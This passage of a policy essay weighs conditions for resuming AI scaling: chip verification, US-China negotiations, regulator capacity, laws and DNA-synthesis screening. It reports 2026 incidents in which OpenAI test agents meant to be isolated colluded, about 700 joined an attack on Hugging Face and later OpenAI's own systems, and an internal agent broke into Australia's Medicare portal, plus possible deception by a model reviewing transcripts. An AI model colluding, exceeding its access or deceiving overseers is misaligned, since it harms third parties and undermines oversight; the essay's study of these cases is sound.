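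New chips are easier to track because few companies design or make them. In Plan A, the United States and China tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to the factories. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a global registry and a record of each chip's owners from the factory onwards.

The chips then go to monitored sites. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could start monitoring immediately with simple methods, sending inspectors to count the chips in a data centre and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Chips could eventually report their own location, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work for chips that inspectors had never found, because the owner could choose not to install the required software update.

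The last step, and probably the hardest, is to tell training from ordinary use. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions by itself. Inspectors could therefore measure the traffic between groups of chips, or rerun a sample of the declared work and check that the results match. The distinction has become less clear because developers now do a lot of training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes. Most of the computation in this training goes into producing answers, which looks like ordinary use. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that would enforce limits directly, such as chips that stop working without a renewed licence or that connect only to a fixed set of other chips. They acknowledge that such hardware isn't ready. Until it is, Scher and colleagues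 would give inspectors continuous physical access.

Friedman is less optimistic than *Introducing Plan A* about having the monitoring technology ready in one or two years. He points out that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. Both views could be right if the work is quick once it is funded.

Monitoring chips becomes less effective as better algorithms let each chip achieve more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP now would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years, and the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could get it in 18 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. Governments would check compliance through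 interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, which they consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

### What the missing 1.5% means for trust

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. If a country owned ten million H100-equivalents and hid the other 1.5%, those 150,000 chips could complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in under five hours, by the formula above. Finding 98.5% of the chips would therefore not come close to guaranteeing compliance with Scher and colleagues' limit.

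Plan A tolerates the missing chips because its test is instead how long a covert project would need to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade with so few chips, so the parties should aim to get what they want from the deal before then. The estimate is shaky, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

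A covert project with a given number of hidden chips is a greater threat during a long hold on scaling than under a rising ceiling. During a hold, the legal frontier doesn't advance, so the covert project only has to pass a fixed level. Under a rising ceiling, it would have to overtake monitored projects that are still advancing and have about 65 times as many chips as it does.

But resuming scaling also helps anyone cheating on the agreement, because Plan A requires developers to publish their research. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that someone would probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers may share. Another pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding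 out. Someone defending Plan A replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Slow algorithmic progress is therefore important to any agreement that relies on counting chips, since neither publishing research nor restricting it fully solves the problem.

*Introducing Plan A* calls the arrangement "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices and the inspectors, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He is right that some trust remains, though far less than if each government had to take the other's word. Military sites would be the hardest case, since they are the obvious place to hide chips. Sun Chenghao writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China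 and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, that nuclear and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term.

### Is China's agreement necessary?

Amodei's essays put domestic measures first, and the November one has little about coordination with authoritarian governments. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could probably make the risks very small, although Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Lifland's group expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and replies that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

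A country that slows down alone can do so only for as long as its lead lasts before others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days fits within the American lead but doesn't gain much time. Lifland's group projects that, with the waiting period, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. The group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

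The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long safety takes. If a year were enough, the United States could perhaps gain that time through its existing lead and tighter controls on chip exports. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". A lead in chips could slow a rival down, though it isn't the same as a lead in models. If safety takes five years, domestic policy can't provide enough time.

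Readiness conditions strengthen Lifland's side of this argument. Even if researchers solved alignment next year, a pause that lasted until regulators and defences were ready would continue for years, and China would have to take part. Domestic measures would still have to come early, because foreign inspectors can't enter a privately owned American data centre until American law allows it.

### Terms that Washington and Beijing could both accept

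Friedman's main objection is that the United States and China may not find terms they both accept. To attract China, Plan A offers it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a stronger international project that exposed their research and limited their military. Better verification won't help if no terms suit both sides.

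*Introducing Plan A* has a reply, which is that AI would create such an enormous surplus that everyone could be satisfied. This works for wealth but not for relative power, as an example in the same post shows. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, then after ten years the American economy would have gained on the Chinese by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2.5}{2.0}\right)^{10} \approx 9$$

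and the United States could easily crush its rival. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. An agreement on how to scale AI turns into an agreement on how fast each economy may grow, which is a much bigger thing to ask for than a count of chips.

A better reply is to compare the deal with what the United States would get without one. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would give up a lead of about six months, which it might lose anyway, and they list this loss among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. In return, the United States would get limits on Chinese AI that it could verify through inspections. Whether American leaders find the trade worthwhile depends on whether they fear uncontrolled AI more than a tie with China. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

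Friedman expects other countries with leverage, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, to bargain too, asking for security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits.

The two camps are closer on how to begin, though they disagree about whether there is time to go slowly. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their agreement that begins with transparency and confidence-building.

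### What governments have agreed by December 2026

So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. As Xiao and colleagues recount, the two governments first met for an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that nuclear weapons must always remain under human control.

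In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes these as useful steps but no major breakthrough. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

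Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither account mentions a limit on training, a count of chips or an inspection.

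Chip policy is moving away from joint control. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see these curbs as a test of a fragile détente. In July, Asia Times (2026) had already reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and expected it to tighten its controls anyway. For Plan A to work, the United States would have to let China help audit the supply chain that it now uses to hold China back.

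The United Nations General Assembly set up a broader forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in 2025, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part, but the forum covers only non-military AI and cannot set binding limits.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unresolved issues are mainly about tariffs. The incident channel could help if scaling resumed under an agreement, since each government would need to find out quickly whether strange behaviour by the other's AI was an accident or an attack. But neither side can use it to learn how many chips the other has.

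### Tests the parties could run before raising the ceiling

A written agreement would be weak evidence that the parties could manage further scaling, so the conditions for resuming could require them to pass some practical tests first.

One is a trial search, in which each government hides several clusters of chips on its own territory and the other's inspectors try to find them within a set time, using only their treaty powers. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be a sensible size, because it could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about a month. Inspectors would have to find all of 29 clusters that the hosts had placed at random to show, with 95% confidence, that they can find at least 90% of such clusters. To show a detection rate of at least 98.5% with the same confidence, they would have to find all of 199. (Plan A's estimate is easier to meet, since it counts chips, and most chips are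 in data centres too big to hide.) Each government would also be tempted to save its best hiding places for real use, so even a perfect score would somewhat overstate the inspectors' ability.

The parties could also add up every AI chip that factories have shipped, subtract the chips inspectors have counted and the broken ones they have seen destroyed, and require the unexplained remainder to stay below an agreed number. That number should be absolute, for the reason Scher and colleagues give.

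Operators at a trial data centre could test whether inspectors can recognise training by disguising a training run as ordinary use on some days. The inspectors would have to identify those days without seeing the model's weights or the users' data. Building the facilities for this doesn't require a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a government-led consortium build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without that country's help, which would give each side a check on the inspectors' reports.

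The parties could come closest to a full rehearsal by raising the compute ceiling very slightly. Under Scher and colleagues' limits, they could move it from $10^{24}$ to $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on an agreed date. Models of that size would probably still be weaker than those already in use, so a mistake would do little harm. Evaluators from both countries would test the new models separately and compare scores. Each government would also arrange for one of its developers to exceed the new ceiling slightly, without telling the other side when. The parties would pass if each side's inspectors noticed the other's breach, reported it through the incident channel and saw the run stop within a set number of days.

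## What would governments have to be able to do?

Inspectors who count chips can show that a country has kept to a compute limit, but not that the models trained under the limit are safe to run or that a developer would notice if one escaped. Checking those things falls mainly to the government of the country where the developer works, and the job has five parts.

| Part of oversight | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
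|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing inside developers | Models, records of what they did, staff interviews, incident reports | An accurate account of what the models can do and have done | The developer doesn't notice a problem, doesn't report it, or chooses what to show |
| Judging what is seen | That account, safety tests, skilled evaluators | A finding on how dangerous a model is | Nobody knows how much testing is enough, or the evaluators run out of time |
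| Legal power to stop a model | The finding, and a law that applies to the model | An order that the developer must obey | The law covers only released models, or lets evaluators only advise |
| Speed of decision | Staff on call, and officials with authority to act | An order that arrives before the harm | The warning sits in an inbox, or the law takes effect years later |
| Continuity across elections | Legislation, long-term funding, permanent staff | The same oversight under the next government | A new leader cancels it |

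Two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, tested several of these parts.

### What outsiders could see at OpenAI

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

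In that time, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. To check whether their records were complete, the investigators took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check could reveal a gap in the transcripts but not something missing from both.

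OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes it.

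The investigators' first visit was meant to be their only one, and they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and a substantially different report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have refused.

METR had earlier said that such an investigation needs enough access to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they couldn't run the main model, and the role of training was out of scope. One commenter on the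 LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted companies to allow the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and suggested that the law should compel them to do so after serious incidents if they don't.

Even with legal access, a regulator would have too much material to read in full. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to hand most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception. The review used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI's own search for past incidents covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). At $300 each, reviewing a billion runs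 would cost $300 billion. Ordinary runs are much shorter and would be far cheaper to check, but a regulator would still have to sample them and spend much of its effort testing whether the developer's own monitoring works.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would stay at an AI company for months or years instead of six days. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff has called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and his *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) argues for a law that makes every company accept them.

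The model comes from banking, where federal supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and report to their agency, so they can spot trouble that a bank would leave out of its published accounts. Supervisors also have to make banks fix the problems they find. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

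One reason supervisors may hold back is capture, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees. This can happen without corruption. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it acknowledges in a footnote to its report that it depends on good relationships with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. Other evaluators who rely on invitations probably feel the same pressure. Evaluators embedded in a company would feel it every day, working among people they like and might one day want to work for.

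A legal right of entry would remove evaluators' fear of not being invited back. It would also help if someone other than the company chose and paid the evaluators, and if they moved on to evaluate a different company every year or two. The White House's AI task force has started with a weaker arrangement. It has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Auditors hired by a developer have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it.

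Capture can also happen when lawmakers write the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than a rival bill already in Congress and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. At the state level, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding bills failed and that those that passed mostly mirror what the industry already does.

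### How the news reached Canberra

The second incident shows what happens when a government has no access at all and has to wait to be told. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age has reconstructed what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

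OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

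The news therefore reached the people who would have to decide what to do 92 days after the break-in. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more passed before it told the agency, and the last nine passed inside the government. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took too long to disclose the breach. He was right, but the largest delay came before OpenAI had recorded a breach to disclose.

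A reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle stage. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident. If OpenAI had told Services Australia within 15 days of recording the breach, the 92 days would have fallen to 78, and with a 72-hour deadline to 66. It isn't clear that either law would have applied. Both require reports to American state officials, and the breach might not have counted as critical because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. To shorten the first stage, a government would need rules about how closely developers monitor their agents.

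Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three Australian government systems besides Medicare may have been affected. Australia has no power to place evaluators at OpenAI's offices in California. Most countries also lack that power, and the incident channel the United States and China agreed in September doesn't include them. If developers are to train stronger models after a hold, governments that can inspect those developers will need a duty to warn other governments.

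### Judging what evaluators find

The American government's main body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic proposes compulsory tests above a compute threshold, covering four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that would speed up the other three.

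Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it. Showing that a model lacks one is much harder, since a better test might bring it out. An opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing to count as safe. It concludes that the government should license private verifiers, because a market would attract money and talent to the science of testing. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Governments could combine the two ideas by having private groups invent tests, deciding which ones a model must pass, and employing enough staff to repeat them.

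According to the same critique, under the framework it examines, CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may release the model anyway if CAISI misses its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore approve models by default. Under a hold, the default would have to be reversed, so that the ceiling stays where it is until the evaluators finish. That is safer, but a government that wants the hold to last forever could easily keep it in place by understaffing its evaluators. A sensible agreement would require each party to fund enough evaluators to finish within a set time.

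### Who can stop a model

Existing American laws mostly help officials see what AI developers are doing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act is stronger. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it gives the European Commission enforcement powers over such models from August 2026.

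| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What it lets overseers see | How they could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | No approval step |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No approval step |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No approval step |
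| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | Risk assessments and serious-incident reports; the Commission can demand documents and test models | The Commission can order a model off the EU market |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the US House | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency halts |
| MONITOR Act | US Senate bill | Tests by independent organisations | No release without approval |
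| FRONTIER Act (revised) | US House bill | Tests by independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The three federal proposals are not law. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked for compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties.

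Most of these powers depend on a company releasing a model, yet neither of the 2026 incidents began with a product on sale. An internal agent without the usual safeguards broke into the Medicare portal, and about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Requiring a licence for public release would have stopped neither incident. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally. Even that might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing the model. Overseers also need some say over how developers run their tests, particularly over what agents can reach during them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* similarly argues that developers should have to disclose information before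 training begins and before they use a system internally.

A government taking part in a hold would also need the power to limit training itself, which most of these laws don't grant. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing frontier models, and then hold them to those limits. With that power, an official could enforce a staged ceiling and raise it when appropriate.

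### Quick decisions and lasting ones

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and the last meaningful activity came on 13 July, so even a report due within 72 hours would probably have arrived too late to affect it. Reports help officials decide what to allow next, but someone at the company has to stop an attack that is already under way. An official's order to stop is useful only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain technically able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

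Governments also need to change the rules quickly, and presidents do this faster than legislatures. In June, Trump ordered officials to finish a framework for reviewing frontier models by 1 August, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they met the deadline. In Congress, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would have to learn about it mainly from voluntary reviews, leaks and the companies themselves. If the recent doubling rate continued, the tasks that AI can do alone would become about 23 times as long during those 18 months.

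Secrecy is one of two drawbacks that partly offset the speed of presidential orders. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish the June framework. If the standard is private, outsiders can't tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. Anthropic wants any power to block models to come with protections against political favouritism, and publishing the standards would be an obvious first step.

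The other drawback is that orders are easy to undo. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists President Biden's 2023 order on AI as defunct. CAISI began under Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and its testing agreements survived the change of president only after officials renegotiated them (CGTN, 2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and its own funding. Trump's own policy also shifted within weeks. In May he cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary reviews because he disliked the text, and in June he signed a revised version (Fortune, 2026).

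So the United States has kept an institution, but each president can rewrite its terms. An act of Congress would be much harder to reverse, but there might be little time to show that it works. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028, less than five months before the next president takes office.

### Can governments practise without stronger AI?

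Pausing scaling until regulators are competent might deprive them of the experience they need to become competent. Nobody could have practised investigating 1,200 colluding agents in 2023, because models then couldn't work together like that. Amodei argues that early models were too weak to teach alignment researchers much, and the same applies to oversight. He also argues that safety laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have risked imposing pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. On this view, governments should let scaling continue and learn as they go.

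The objection has some force for judging models, since new abilities bring failures no one has seen before, but it is much weaker for the other parts. The failure in Canberra was that an urgent email went to a public inbox, and any agency can find that sort of fault with a drill. A developer could send a realistic but false incident report in the middle of the night, with only the head of the agency told in advance, and time how long it took to reach someone with authority to act. A regulator could order a company to shut down a minor model for an hour, to test whether the order is lawful and the switch works.

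Evaluators can also practise on a model that a developer has trained to hide a particular unwanted behaviour. A team with an embedded evaluator's access would have a month to find the behaviour without being told what it was. This would test their methods on known faults but prepare them less well for unknown ones. To learn about those, they would need somewhat stronger models. A staged ceiling would provide these at a pace the evaluators could keep up with, and if they missed something serious at one stage, the parties could wait before moving to the next.

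Evaluators can also still learn a lot from existing models. METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training or whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Government evaluators could answer these questions during a pause in scaling if they had the legal right to run the model that OpenAI has made inaccessible.

Continuity of oversight is the one requirement that nobody can rehearse. If ending a hold required American oversight to have survived a change of president, the hold could not end before 2029. The parties would more likely settle for a law that funds the regulator for several years and names the officials who can act, and accept that a later government might repeal it.

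## When would defences against AI-assisted pandemics be good enough?

A competent regulator could keep a company from releasing a model that would help someone start a pandemic. But a developer in another country might release a similar model, or someone might steal one. If a person then used it to start a pandemic, the number of deaths would depend on how soon health systems noticed the new disease and how well they slowed its spread.

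Biology is the usual example of a field where attackers have the advantage over defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains that a biological agent copies itself, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster with no further work from the attacker. Developing a treatment takes much longer, and many viruses still have no cure. Defenders then have to make billions of doses and get them to people who may not want them. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (IFP, 2026) points out that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

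Defenders have one advantage because some protections work against almost any pathogen. A good mask filters out a new virus about as well as it filters out influenza. Governments could therefore use a hold to build much of the defence before they know which pathogen they will face.

### How much AI helps beginners

AI systems overtook experts on written biology tests in early 2025. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

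The best evidence from a real laboratory is less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. The tasks were proxies for the skills needed to work with viruses. Of the people with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without it.

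So few people finished the nonprofit Active Site's trial of AI help for novices in molecular biology that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the AI group had more success at 16 of 17 steps. A later analysis of the same data estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably didn't give beginners the skills of a virologist, but they may have helped somewhat. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, discusses the trial alongside another study from the same month, in which beginners with AI did better on written biology tasks. The contrast suggests that a lack of practical skill held people back more than a lack of knowledge did.

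Models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, because of what AI agents can now do, many of the checks DNA suppliers run on orders may be inadequate without further fixes. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, helped pay for the laboratory trial.

The parties to a hold would want to repeat that trial with current models and many more people. Researchers would need about 700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%. The results could also inform a decision to raise the ceiling, since they would show whether the newest models had made the threat worse.

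### Could safeguards on models be enough?

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also scan conversations for signs of misuse and close suspicious accounts. If every capable model had safeguards that worked, a beginner would get little help from any model, and the other defences would be less urgent.

Open-weight models are the main problem with relying on safeguards on the leading models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing, and can run it on a private computer where no company can monitor its use. Nobody can recall the copies. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data would help, but a determined user might be able to add it back. Safeguards on the leading models are therefore a temporary protection, useful mainly during the adaptation buffer, the period before open-weight models reach the same level. Open-weight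 models could also catch up during a hold.

The heads of several AI companies don't seem to think their own safeguards are enough. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in June to ask for a law requiring suppliers to screen their orders.

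### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a supplier can compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check that the customer is a real researcher with a reason to want it. IFP and its partners considered more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as screening DNA orders.

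How much of the nucleic acid synthesis market already screens depends on whether one counts orders or suppliers. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right if large suppliers fill most of the orders and some small ones screen without advertising it. The share of suppliers is more useful for judging security, because an attacker can choose which supplier to use.

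Some screening is also poor. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of a dangerous virus's genome from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium.

IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In its modelling, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because an attacker can easily find one that doesn't, and the benefits grow quickly only above 50–60%. If 80% screened and nine in ten of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would still have a 28% chance of going through, so IFP also relies on deterrence. It compares screening to hidden trackers that lead police to car thieves. These sharply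 reduced car theft in American cities, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

Suppliers pay for screening but everyone benefits from it, so a company that skips the checks can undercut one that does them. This is a bigger obstacle than the expense itself. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. It also reports an estimate that compulsory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent.

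Laws could fix that, but so far they are patchy. The table combines IFP's count of companies that sell gene-length DNA with the legal position described in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), updated for the new American policy.

| Location | Share of suppliers | Screening rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | No national rules; some large suppliers screen voluntarily |
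| United States | 25% | Buyers with federal research money must use certified suppliers, in full from October 2027 |
| European Union | 11% | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| Elsewhere | 31% | Voluntary guidance in the UK, a stalled bill in New Zealand, and no rules in many other countries |

The White House issued the American DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more units of DNA, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded work, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates is about 25% of American research on human pathogens. A future president could revise the policy, and the agency that has to test the suppliers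 may not get the money for it.

Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory are another gap. The new policy covers their sale, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that many older ones are already in use (Wang Fang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, *China Science Daily*). California passed a law on makers of this equipment in September (CalMatters, 2026, *AB 1864*). Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing the machines.

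### Noticing an outbreak early

Infected people shed traces of a virus into the sewers, so a laboratory can test a whole city with one sample from a treatment plant. This testing is cheap. The American programme has cost about $125 million a year, less than 40 cents per person, although the White House's 2026 budget proposal would have cut it to about $25 million.

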